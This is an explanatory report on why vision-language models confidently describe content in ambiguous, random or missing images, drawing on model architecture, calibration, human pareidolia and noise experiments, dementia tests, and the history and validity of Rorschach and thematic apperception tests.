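# Vision-language models finding confident meaning in ambiguous or random images

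## How a vision-language model answers, and what counts as an unsupported reading

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and answers in text, or that scores how well different texts match an image. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and help read medical scans. Most of these images show something definite, but a photograph can come out blank, a wood grain can look like a face, or an upload can fail. VLMs often answer in these cases too, naming a person, an object or a disease with no sign of doubt. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) report in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* that Qwen2-VL, a small open model, described a person in plain patches of a single colour.

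An unsupported reading is a statement that an image contains something, made without adequate evidence in the image. Whether the evidence is adequate depends on what the model received and exactly what it stated.

### Generative models

Most VLMs that people talk to are generative, meaning they write their answers. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe the design as an image encoder, followed by a small network called a projector and then a language model.

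The image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The models trained in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cut images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. The encoder adds information about each patch's position to its vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where each vector can draw on all the others (a mechanism called self-attention), so the vector for a patch of brown fur may come to reflect the dog around it. The number of vectors depends on the size of the image and not on what it shows, so a blank wall yields as many as a crowded street.

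A language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works with its own, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector turns each into a vector of 5,120 numbers (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). Some models also reduce the number of vectors at this stage. The projector in Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

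The language model now receives one long sequence, made up of the converted image vectors and the vectors for the words of the question. It processes the image vectors exactly as if they were words. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of what comes next. The system picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write in this form, with t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer:

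p(answer | image, question) = p(t₁ | image, question) × p(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × …

Every token the model generates becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. Once an answer begins with "The person in the picture", the most likely continuations give that person clothes and a posture.

Without the image, the formula gives the language prior, which is what the model would tend to say from the text alone. If the question is about the colour of a banana, "yellow" gets most of the probability even without a picture. To measure how much the picture adds, Lee and colleagues run the same model on the same question without it, which they call a blind control. A clear photograph of a green banana ought to move the probability to "green", but a picture that carries little information may leave the answer close to the prior. The language model is also by far the largest part of the system.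 In the main model that Lee and colleagues built, an encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a projector of 50 million feed a language model of 743 billion, which had learned from text alone.

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. They first adjusted only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions, and then the projector and the language model together, on 158,000 instructions with answers. Both stages raised the probability of a reference answer given the image and the question. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the second set from captions and object coordinates, without the pictures, and for the conversational part the team used only questions with definite answers. In such data, few if any questions are followed by a statement that the picture does not settle the answer. Later models learn from far more varied material (one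 phase of Qwen3-VL's training used about a trillion tokens), so the LLaVA recipe only suggests where the habit of answering could come from.

The design is still changing. Most models start from an encoder that was pretrained separately, but Brown and colleagues point to Kimi K3, whose makers trained the encoder from scratch along with the language model, and to "encoder-free" models, which feed image patches almost directly into the language model. All of these designs turn pixels into vectors and use a language model to continue the sequence.

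### Contrastive models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its whole input into a single vector. It does not generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the encoders together on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each step, the program compared every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusted the encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N mismatched ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, called cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This training is called contrastive because it contrasts true pairs with mismatched ones.

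To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a list of candidate texts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP computes the picture's similarity to each text and multiplies it by a constant to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

Suppose a patch of grey noise has a similarity of 0.22 to "a human face", 0.20 to "an animal face" and 0.19 to "a cartoon face". With a multiplier of 100, the largest that Radford and colleagues allowed, the scores are 22, 20 and 19, and the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The 84 per cent means only that the noise is slightly more similar to the first text than to the other two. Adding a fourth candidate, "a grey texture", with a similarity of 0.25 lowers the probability of a human face to about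 5 per cent, although neither the image nor its similarity to "a human face" has changed. CLIP returns whichever text matches best and, as Chen and colleagues note, requires no minimum amount of evidence.

The two designs share parts. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists CLIP and the similar SigLIP among the most popular encoders inside generative VLMs. But a generative model can write "this is a plain grey patch" unprompted, while CLIP can return that answer only if someone has put it on the list.

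### Four kinds of input

A sharp photograph of a dog on a lawn supports the statement "a dog on grass", so a good answer says this without hedging. A model that hedged even about clear images would be of little use.

Ambiguous images have more than one defensible reading. Examples include the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and many inkblots, shadows and reflections. A good answer gives several readings, or names the one that stands out and says that others are possible. Answering only "a duck" for the duck-rabbit drawing is not exactly wrong, but most people would want to know that it can also be seen as a rabbit.

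Random or structureless images, such as television static or a patch of one colour, depict no object. A model can still describe their properties with full confidence, for example as plain grey or as coloured dots in no apparent order. The border between these images and ambiguous ones is not sharp, because static can resemble something by chance. But an experimenter who generated the static knows that nobody put a pattern there.

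A generative model receives different inputs for a blank image and a missing one. A blank image still produces a full set of image vectors, but when there is no image, the language model receives only the question. (This case doesn't arise for CLIP, which cannot classify without an image vector.) A good answer points out that no image has arrived. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls a confident description of an image that nobody supplied a mirage. A failed upload is enough to make a mirage possible.

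The question also matters. If a user requires a one-word answer from a fixed list without a "none of these" option, the model has no good answer for an image of static.

### Resemblance and assertion

"This looks like a face" and "there is a person here" are different claims. People who notice a smile in wood grain will make the first claim and deny the second. A VLM that makes the first claim about the same wood is correctly reporting a resemblance, but if it makes the second, it is wrong. A one-word answer such as "human" is ambiguous, because it might mean that the pattern has human features or that a human being is in the picture. In medicine, the two kinds of claim can lead to different treatment. "A shadow that resembles a nodule" is a reason to look again, while "a nodule" is a finding. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of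 a model that reports inflammation in a normal medical image.

A claim of resemblance can also be unsupported, as when a model says an image "looks like a face" but nothing in it is arranged like one. Checking such a claim requires an outside standard, such as whether most human viewers notice the face, or whether the model still reports it after someone scrambles the features.

An unsupported reading can also be true. Suppose a user asks whether anyone is in a picture but forgets to attach it, and the model answers "yes, one person". The photograph on the user's phone does show one person, a friend. The answer is still an unsupported reading, because the model received no information about what the photograph shows.

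AI researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, a term they use broadly. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim about an object, attribute, relation or event that the input contradicts or fails to support. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates faithfulness hallucinations, which misdescribe the image, from factuality hallucinations, which misstate facts about the world. Unsupported readings are faithfulness hallucinations.

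Clinicians use "hallucination" more narrowly. *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases* defines a hallucination as a percept with no external stimulus, such as a person seen in an empty chair, and an illusion as a misidentified stimulus, such as a chair mistaken for a crouching person. Pareidolia, the perception of a meaningful pattern in an ambiguous or random stimulus, is close to illusion. McCann, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pareidolias are a function of visuoperceptual impairment*, call pareidolias complex visual illusions, though research on dementia also classes them as "minor hallucinations". Readers who move between the two fields can easily confuse the terms, because clinicians use "hallucination" for the case with no stimulus, while Asadi and colleagues call that case a "mirage" and keep "hallucination" for details that a model adds to an input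 it really has.

When applied to a model, "pareidolia" can only describe its answers, without implying anything about experience. A pareidolic answer is a hallucination in the AI sense when it claims more than a resemblance. If a model is shown a socket, for example, "a surprised man" is a hallucination, but "The socket looks like a surprised face" is not.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

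Researchers measure how sure a model is in several ways, which need not agree.

Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. For CLIP, this is the softmax probability of the highest-scoring text. For a generative model, it is the product of the token probabilities described above, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, and a long answer can be worded in many ways, so the measure is easiest to interpret for short answers like "yes" or "no".

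Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked, as in "I am 95 per cent sure". The model generates that sentence token by token like any other, and the stated figure may differ from the model's internal confidence.

A third measure is agreement across repeated samples. At each step, a system can either take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). With random draws, the same question can produce different answers, and the share that match over, say, twenty runs gives a rough idea of how settled the answer is. If the system always takes the most probable token, the runs should all match, so their agreement is uninformative. Even with random draws, a strong language prior can produce the same answer twenty times without any contribution from the image.

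A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a test set consists mostly of clear pictures, good calibration over the whole set can hide very poor calibration on the rest. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence in every answer. It gets 97 of 100 questions about clear photographs right, but only 2 of 10 questions about static. Its calibration looks perfect over the whole set because 99 of its 110 answers are correct, which is 90 per cent. On the static alone, only 20 per cent of its answers are correct.

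Abstention means declining to answer because the image does not settle the question. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studies how models answer questions about missing images, and looks for replies that express uncertainty for that reason or say the question can't be answered without the image. Abstention is the right response there, and also when a user asks for the name of a stranger whose picture offers no clue to it. When a model is shown static and asked what object it shows, it can do better than abstain, because it can correctly answer that there is no object in the image.

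## Why people see patterns in noise

People also often report seeing faces when they look for them in static. Psychologists have studied these reports closely, and most of their methods can be used on models because they require only a set of images and a record of the answers.

### Expectation and evidence

A common account treats perception as a combination of what the eyes take in and what the viewer already expects. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal viewer would combine them:

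odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how strongly the viewer expects a face before looking. The likelihood ratio, which measures the evidence, is the probability of getting this image if a face is present divided by the probability if no face is present. A ratio of 1 means the image doesn't favor either possibility. The table shows how sure three viewers with different prior odds should be, after looking, that a face is present.

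| Belief before looking | Noise (ratio 1) | Vague shape (ratio 2) | Clear photograph (ratio 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A clear photograph brings all three viewers to nearly the same belief, but the vague shape leaves each of them believing roughly what they expected beforehand. Noise is uninformative on average, but a single noise image can by chance look slightly more like a face than most, which gives it a ratio a little above 1. That may be enough for a viewer who already leans towards a face to see one.

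The language prior has a similar role in a VLM, although training does not guarantee that the model combines this prior with the image according to Bayes' rule.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Bayes' rule gives a degree of belief, but participants in an experiment usually have to answer "yes" or "no". Signal detection theory describes how an observer turns that belief into an answer. It distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well the observer can tell faces from noise, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes".

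Suppose each image gives an observer some amount of evidence for a face. The amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for noise images and 1 for images with a face. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. A "yes" to a real face is a hit, and a "yes" to noise is a false alarm.

Anna sets her threshold at 0.5. Of the images with a face, 69 per cent exceed it, and so do 31 per cent of the noise images. Ben sets his at 0, which gives him 84 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms. An experimenter who knows only these percentages can work backwards with two formulas, in which z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve:

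d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For Anna, z is about 0.5 for hits and −0.5 for false alarms, so her sensitivity, d′, is 1.0 and her criterion, c, is 0. For Ben, the values are about 1.0 and 0, so his d′ is also 1.0, but his c is −0.5. A negative c means a lenient criterion. Ben reports many more faces in noise than Anna does, but he is just as good at telling faces from noise.

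The criterion connects this theory to Bayes' rule. Anna's criterion is best for somebody who expects a face in half of the images and minds both kinds of error equally. Ben's would be best for somebody who expects a face in 62 per cent of them. But Ben may instead hate missing a face, or think that the experimenter wants him to say "yes". We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right.

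Answers are even less informative about sensitivity when every image is noise. If Carla guesses by tossing a coin, her hit and false-alarm rates are both 50 per cent and her d′ is 0, but on noise alone her answers look the same as Ben's. Measuring sensitivity requires some images that contain the pattern.

### Experiments with pure noise

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed a few observers many images of white noise, in which the brightness of each pixel is random, over several sessions. The observers firmly believed that they saw a letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. In the smile experiment, the outline of a face was visible, but the mouth was missing.

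To find out what prompted the reports, Gosselin and Schyns used a method called reverse correlation. In its simplest form, an experimenter averages all the noise images that received a "yes", averages all those that received a "no", and subtracts one average from the other. If the observer had guessed at random, the two averages would both be close to flat grey and nothing would remain. But if the observer says "yes" slightly more often when dark pixels happen to lie along the curve of an S, those pixels come out darker in the "yes" average, and an S appears that no single image contained. The result, a classification image, estimates the observer's template, meaning the pattern the observer was comparing with the noise. (Some image encoders also impose a pattern of their own on white noise, as Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*.)

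In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) ran a much larger study, with 699 students and 480 noise images made of randomly placed dark blobs. Two groups looked for faces and one for letters. The students began with 40 easy trials and 40 harder ones, half of which contained a face or letter. After that, the experimenters showed only noise without telling the students, for up to 600 milliseconds per image. In the instructions, they had warned the students that the task would get very hard and asked them to answer "yes" about half the time.

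Students reported faces in 32 per cent of the noise images in one experiment and 36 per cent in another, where every image included a head-sized oval. They reported letters in 36 per cent. Rieth and colleagues then excluded students who had missed most of the easy targets or made fewer than five false reports. This raised the figures to between 38 and 41 per cent, partly because excluding students with few false reports raises the average. After the experiments, the vast majority of students said they were convinced that some of the images had contained targets.

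The training trials show how much the situation contributed. In the first face experiment, the students included in the analysis reported faces on only 5 per cent of the noise images during the easy training trials, but on 39 per cent in the main phase. The experimenters made the noise the same way throughout. In the main phase, however, clear faces no longer appeared for comparison, and the students still had the instruction to say "yes" about half the time. In signal detection terms, they had relaxed their criterion for reporting a face.

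According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*, Jiangang Liu and colleagues told 25 Chinese participants that half of the images contained a target (*Seeing Jesus in toast*, 2014). The participants reported seeing faces in 34 per cent of pure-noise images and letters in 38 per cent.

Some of these reports may reflect compliance with the task. In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* (2020), Salge, Pollmann and Reeder repeated the face task with 42 people, then told 37 others to say "yes" only if they thought they had really seen a face. The new wording seemed to reduce the reports, but the evidence for a difference was weak (a Bayes factor of 1.7, where 1 means that the data favour neither side). In a pilot with three seconds of moving noise, participants answered "no face" on 89 per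 cent of trials. Rates also vary widely between people, from 8 per cent to more than 50 per cent of images among the 16 participants in an earlier experiment that Salge and colleagues cite.

It is also unclear how far the reports depend on the details of the noise. Rieth and colleagues computed classification images from 173 to 201 students per experiment. Dark patches near the centre prompted reports of letters, while dark patches scattered across the image, with a bias to the left, prompted reports of faces. When an oval marked the outline of a head, the classification image for faces showed a rough pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. Salge and colleagues applied the same analysis to their smaller groups, who saw no oval, and found no significant pattern. They concluded that neither face-like patterns in the noise nor response bias explained who reported the most faces. However, they measured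 response bias in the training trials with real faces, and the shift from 5 to 39 per cent in the earlier study suggests that people's criterion may change once the faces are gone.

### Hallucination, strong priors and weak evidence

According to the strong-prior account of hallucination, which applies the Bayesian idea to illness, people hallucinate when their expectations outweigh the evidence from their senses. If so, people prone to hallucinations or delusions should also see more patterns in noise.

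*Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals* showed people 40 images with a hidden face and 60 of pure noise. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to each person's answers to estimate how strongly that person expected faces. They found that strong expectations were linked to proneness to psychosis in healthy people. Salge and colleagues found that people with vivid mental imagery reported more faces in noise, although the link was weaker when the instructions were stricter.

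If some people generally rely on their expectations more than others, people susceptible to one illusion should tend to be susceptible to others. *No common factor for illusory percepts* reports no such general tendency, though it does report a link between pareidolia and a tendency to delusions. Studies of schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia, have mixed results. *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia* cites one study that found no correlation between schizotypy and face pareidolia, and another in which people with high schizotypy scores had a more lenient criterion for seeing faces in noise.

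Expectations can also outweigh sensory evidence because that evidence is poor. *You Don't See What I See* linked certain schizotypal traits to both more false alarms and lower sensitivity. A greater willingness to report patterns would not by itself explain the lower sensitivity. The researchers suggest that people with these traits have more random activity in their visual systems, which would make faint patterns harder to detect and false ones more common.

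Dementia is the clearest example of people seeing patterns because the evidence is poor. Many patients with dementia with Lewy bodies, a common degenerative brain disease, have visual hallucinations, and doctors need to distinguish the disease from Alzheimer's. In the noise pareidolia test, patients look at 40 black-and-white noise images, eight of which contain a face. They have up to 30 seconds per image to say whether they see a face and, if so, point to it. The score is the number of the 32 images without a face in which the patient reports seeing one.

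In *The Pareidolia Test*, Mamiya, Nishio and colleagues (2016) gave the test to 52 patients with Lewy body dementia, 52 with Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy people of similar age. The average scores were 7.3, 1.1 and 0.2 respectively. Patients with Lewy body dementia who had hallucinations scored 8.6, against 2.4 for those without. A cut-off of three or more false faces correctly identified 60 per cent of the patients with Lewy body dementia and wrongly included 8 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Clinicians call the first figure the test's sensitivity, which is different from d′. Adding ten blurred photographs of scenes raised the sensitivity to 81 per cent without changing the rate of wrong inclusions. More recently, *Minor hallucinations as an early marker to differentiate dementia with Lewy bodies* reported median scores of 2 for Lewy body dementia and 0 for Alzheimer's disease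 in 121 patients.

The patients with Lewy body dementia also missed more of the real faces, 1.2 out of eight on average, while the healthy group missed none. A more lenient criterion should have led to fewer misses, so these patients must also have been worse at telling faces from noise. McCann and colleagues found a more extreme pattern in patients with posterior cortical atrophy, a dementia that mainly affects visual processing. These patients averaged 26.6 false faces and missed half of the real ones. A high score on the test may therefore reflect poor vision more than a strong expectation of faces.

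The healthy people in the study by Mamiya and colleagues found faces in fewer than 1 per cent of the noise images, while healthy students in the study by Rieth and colleagues did so in more than a third. Even the patients with Lewy body dementia in the first study found them in only 23 per cent. Differences between the tasks explain much of this gap, so a false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows the task. The patients had plenty of time, clear faces for comparison and no instruction to say "yes" half the time. Scoring can also be stricter. In *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease*, examiners asked anyone who said "it looks like a face" whether a face was really there, and counted only a "yes" to that question.

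High confidence also doesn't show that a face is real. In another experiment by Salge and colleagues, 30 people watched continuously changing noise in which faint faces occasionally appeared, and rated their confidence each time they reported a face. Those who reported more illusory faces were less confident than others about the real faces, but no less confident about the illusory ones.

### Lack of control

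A different explanation is that people have a motive for seeing patterns. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, proposed that people who feel they have lost control look for patterns to make the world seem predictable again. Three of their six experiments involved noisy images.

In one of these experiments, some participants first did a puzzle with random feedback, so nothing they did affected whether they were told they were right. All participants then looked at 24 grainy pictures, half of which had contained a hidden object that the experimenters had erased. Those given random feedback saw objects in 5.2 of the 12 erased pictures on average, against 3.5 for the others. With only 36 participants, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time (p = 0.09), which misses the usual 5 per cent standard. Because the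 erased pictures might have kept traces of the object, another experiment used ten random scatters of dots. Participants who had recalled a threat they could not control saw images in 2.9 of them on average, against 0.9 for those who had recalled a threat they could control (25 people, p = 0.04). In the last experiment, participants who had experienced a loss of control but reflected on a value important to them before viewing the pictures saw no more objects in the erased ones than people who had recalled nothing.

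Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, and later work has cast doubt on the idea. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reports seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect other beings, which is the closest of these measures to seeing figures in noise. None showed an effect, and Bayesian analyses favoured the absence of one. A reanalysis of an earlier meta-analysis found a fairly small average effect and strong signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The criticism applies most directly to experiments that ask people to recall a loss of control, as the dot experiment did.

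A follow-up with a similar title, *Lacking Control*, reports two experiments in which people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns in bad circumstances but fewer in good ones. This suggests that mood may matter as much as control. Together, these results make lack of control a doubtful explanation for why people see things in noise.

### What brain recordings show

In experiments with pure noise, people see patterns largely because the experimenter has told them what to look for, so they expect to find it. Faces in electrical sockets and wood grain seem different, since people notice them without looking for them. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* describes two competing explanations. Viewers may actively interpret an ambiguous shape as a face, or an automatic face detector in the brain may respond to anything roughly face-like.

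*Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2020) tested these explanations by timing the brain's response to photographs of 32 objects with an illusory face, 32 similar objects without one and 32 human faces. Viewers rated how easily they could see a face in each picture on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.3 for the illusory faces, 0.7 for the similar objects and almost 10 for the human faces. During the brain recordings, participants only judged whether each picture tilted left or right, so the task didn't encourage them to look for faces.

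The team trained a program to use brain activity to distinguish the kinds of picture people saw. In functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs, responses to illusory faces and similar objects differed in two regions that respond strongly to faces, but not in nearby regions that respond to objects or scenes. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, showed when the difference arose. The program best distinguished illusory faces from similar objects at about 160 milliseconds, the same time as its first peak in distinguishing human faces from objects. Human faces produced another peak at about 260 milliseconds, but illusory faces did not. By about 250 milliseconds, the brain's response to an illusory face resembled its response to other objects.

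This timing suggests a fast detector with a lenient criterion, which rarely misses a face but often raises false alarms that later processing corrects. It is less clear what triggers the detector. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, researchers recorded from face-responsive cells in eight macaques while showing them pictures of face-like objects, some cut into quarters and shuffled. The cells' responses depended more on the objects' parts than on their face-like arrangement.

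Expectation can affect the same regions. Jiangang Liu and colleagues found more activity in the right fusiform face area, one of the face-responsive regions, when participants reported seeing a face in pure noise. But Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, found clear activity in the face regions of only four of nine participants.

People who see a face in an object usually still know what the object is. Stuart and colleagues (2025) flashed pictures of objects in rapid succession and found that viewers detected illusory faces from a glimpse. A face in a piece of food did not stop them from recognising the food, and when they had longer to look, the object's identity dominated what they saw.

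## Inkblot and picture-story tests on people and on models

Unlike people in the noise experiments, who knew which pattern they were looking for, people taking an inkblot test decide for themselves what they see. An examiner shows them a card with a symmetrical blot, asks what it might be, and draws conclusions about them from their answers. Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these conclusions are justified. Researchers now give the same cards to VLMs.

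### From parlour game to test

In the nineteenth century, people folded inked paper to make pictures for fun. Justinus Kerner, a German physician and poet, turned his blots into ghosts and skeletons with a few strokes of the pen and wrote verses about them. In 1895, the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Victor Henri proposed using blots to study imagination. According to Open Culture's *Hermann Rorschach’s Original Rorschach Test* (2013), the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach was so keen on the game, which the Swiss called Klecksography, that his schoolmates nicknamed him Klecks.

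Rorschach began making blots to study the mind in 1917, as Strochlic (2017) recounts in *The Rorschach Test Is More Accurate Than You Think*. He published ten cards in 1921 and died the next year, aged 37. He paid close attention to how people reached their answers, such as whether they used the whole blot or only part of it. *We gave an AI a Rorschach test* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) notes that he wanted to identify disordered thinking, as in schizophrenia, and never intended to measure personality.

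Many later psychologists did use the cards to study personality. They relied on the projective hypothesis, which holds that people reveal something of themselves when they make sense of an unclear stimulus. The Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray introduced in 1935, applies this idea to stories. The examiner shows pictures of ambiguous social situations and asks what is happening, what led up to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it will end. The full set has 31 cards, according to *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026). One is blank, so the test-taker has to invent the whole story.

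In the 1950s and 1960s, critics complained that the Rorschach had no standard procedure and no adequate norms (figures for how ordinary people answer). John Exner responded in 1974 with the Comprehensive System, which gave detailed rules for administering and scoring the test, along with norms for adults and children. The system revived the test's reputation. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) cites a 1995 survey in which 82 per cent of clinical psychologists said they used the Rorschach at least occasionally.

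### Scoring a response

The examiner first shows each card and records what the person says. In the second phase, called the inquiry, the examiner goes back over the answers and asks where in the blot the person saw each thing and what made it look like that.

Imagine a blot in which two tall black shapes lean towards each other and meet at the bottom in a rounded grey mass. Each black shape has a red spot at the top. Someone looks at it and says, "Two waiters lifting a big pot." In the inquiry phase, the person points out the waiters bending over, the pot between them and their red caps. Under Exner's system, the main scores would look roughly like this:

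| Category | What the examiner scores | Score for the waiters |
|---|---|---|
| Location | How much of the blot the person used | W, for the whole blot |
| Determinants | Which features prompted the answer | M for human movement (lifting) and FC for colour combined with a definite shape (the caps) |
| Content | What kind of thing the person saw | H for whole human figures, with further codes for the caps and the pot |
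| Form quality | How well the object fits the shape of the blot | o ("ordinary"), if many people see human figures there |

If the person had described only one of the black shapes, the location score would be D, for a detail that people commonly pick out. The answer "Blood, because it's red" would get C, for pure colour, since the shape played no part.

The examiner scores form quality using a table based on the answers of many earlier test-takers. An answer that is common for the part of the blot being described gets an "o". A rare answer that still fits the outline, perhaps "two bears", gets a "u" for unusual. An answer that ignores the outline, such as "a bicycle", gets a minus. The other three categories mainly describe the answer, but form quality also measures how well the blot supports it, which provides the kind of outside standard that a claim of resemblance needs.

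The examiner asks what the blot might be, and both people know that it is a blot, so nobody marks "two waiters" as a mistake on the grounds that the card contains only ink. A minus score for "a bicycle" means that the blot looks little like one, and doesn't imply that the person believed a bicycle was there.

The examiner then adds up the scores over all ten cards and interprets the totals. A high share of minus answers is supposed to indicate distorted perception. Examiners have taken answers involving human movement as a sign of imagination and empathy, and answers based only on colour as a sign of poorly controlled emotion. The long dispute over the test is mostly about these interpretations.

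### The dispute over validity

A useful test has to be reliable, meaning that different scorers reach similar results, and valid, meaning that the results relate to what the test is supposed to measure. Lilienfeld and colleagues found problems with both.

They cite a study in which two graduate students, each with at least three years' experience of the system, scored the same 40 records. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was below 0.85 for about half of the scores. Agreement on the share of minus answers was only 0.62 in one group of test-takers and 0.66 in the other, while the subtests of a standard intelligence test reach at least 0.90. Even trained people often disagree about form quality, which may be the most relevant score for this report's subject.

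The norms also made healthy people look ill. When researchers tested 123 Californians who were not patients, about one in six scored in the pathological range on an index of schizophrenia, and 29 per cent gave at least one answer involving a reflection. Such answers were supposed to be a rare sign of narcissism.

Another problem is that people may give as many answers as they like. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something violent or gloomy as someone who gives 14. Among psychiatric patients, those who gave more answers tended to look more disturbed on several indexes. In the 1960s, Wayne Holtzman and colleagues addressed this with a test that allowed only one answer for each of its 45 blots, but few clinicians adopted it.

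Even a valid score can be of little use in practice. Suppose a score flags 60 per cent of people with some disorder and 10 per cent of people without it. In a study where half the participants have the disorder, 86 per cent of those flagged have it. In a clinic where only 5 per cent of clients have it, the figure falls to 24 per cent. Lilienfeld and colleagues warned that most studies compare groups of roughly equal size, which makes tests look more useful than they are. They concluded that research supported only a small number of Rorschach and TAT scores.

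Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013) judged some scores more favourably in *The Validity of Individual Rorschach Variables*. They combined the results of peer-reviewed studies on the 65 main scores in Exner's system, one score at a time. The average correlation with outside evidence, such as a diagnosis or an observer's rating, was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation with people's self-reports was only 0.08. By their criteria, 13 scores had excellent support, 17 good, 10 modest and 13 little or none. They found no relevant studies for the other 12.

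The best-supported scores mostly concerned perception and thinking. One of them, the Perceptual-Thinking Index, combines poor form quality with signs of illogical reasoning. These results partly persuaded some of the test's critics. Howard Garb had called for a moratorium on using the Rorschach in clinics and courts. *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion* quotes a later statement withdrawing that call as it applied to the "Cognitive Quartet", a group of scores that concern cognitive ability. Damion Searls draws a similar distinction in Strochlic's article, saying that the test is about "how you see, not what you see".

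Mihura and colleagues left out unpublished work, so publication bias may have inflated their averages. Lilienfeld and colleagues had found that published studies of projective tests for detecting child sexual abuse reported much larger effects than unpublished ones. But according to both reviews, how well a person's answers fit the shape of the blot reveals more than most of the symbolic meanings examiners have attached to them.

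### Interpreters see patterns too

Clinicians who used poorly supported scores often said they had seen them work. In *Illusory Correlation as an Obstacle to the Use of Valid Psychodiagnostic Signs*, Chapman and Chapman (1969) investigated how this could happen. They asked clinicians which Rorschach answers they had noticed among homosexual men, because psychiatry then treated homosexuality as a disorder. The clinicians mostly named answers with an obvious association, such as buttocks or women's clothing. Research had found no link between these answers and homosexuality. It had found some support for two less obvious signs, including seeing a monster on one card, but clinicians rarely mentioned them.

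The Chapmans then showed students a series of cards, each with an answer and a description of the supposed patient who had given it. They paired these so that no answer went with any one kind of patient more than another. The students nonetheless reported the same links as the clinicians. In further experiments, the Chapmans built in a real link between the less obvious signs and homosexuality, but the students still tended to miss it and report the false one.

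Like people who expect a face in noise, the students reported the pattern they expected. Professional experience doesn't necessarily help, because a clinician who remembers the cases that fit and forgets the rest will only become more confident. In an inkblot test, both the person looking at the blot and the person interpreting the answers can therefore read too much into what they see.

### First attempts with models

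In 2018, Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan at MIT presented Norman, an image-captioning program named after the murderer in *Psycho*, which they called a "psychopath". MIT Media Lab's *Norman* explains that the team trained it on captions from an internet forum about death, then compared its captions for Rorschach blots with those of a program trained on ordinary pictures. Norman described a man being electrocuted in a blot that the ordinary program described as birds on a branch.

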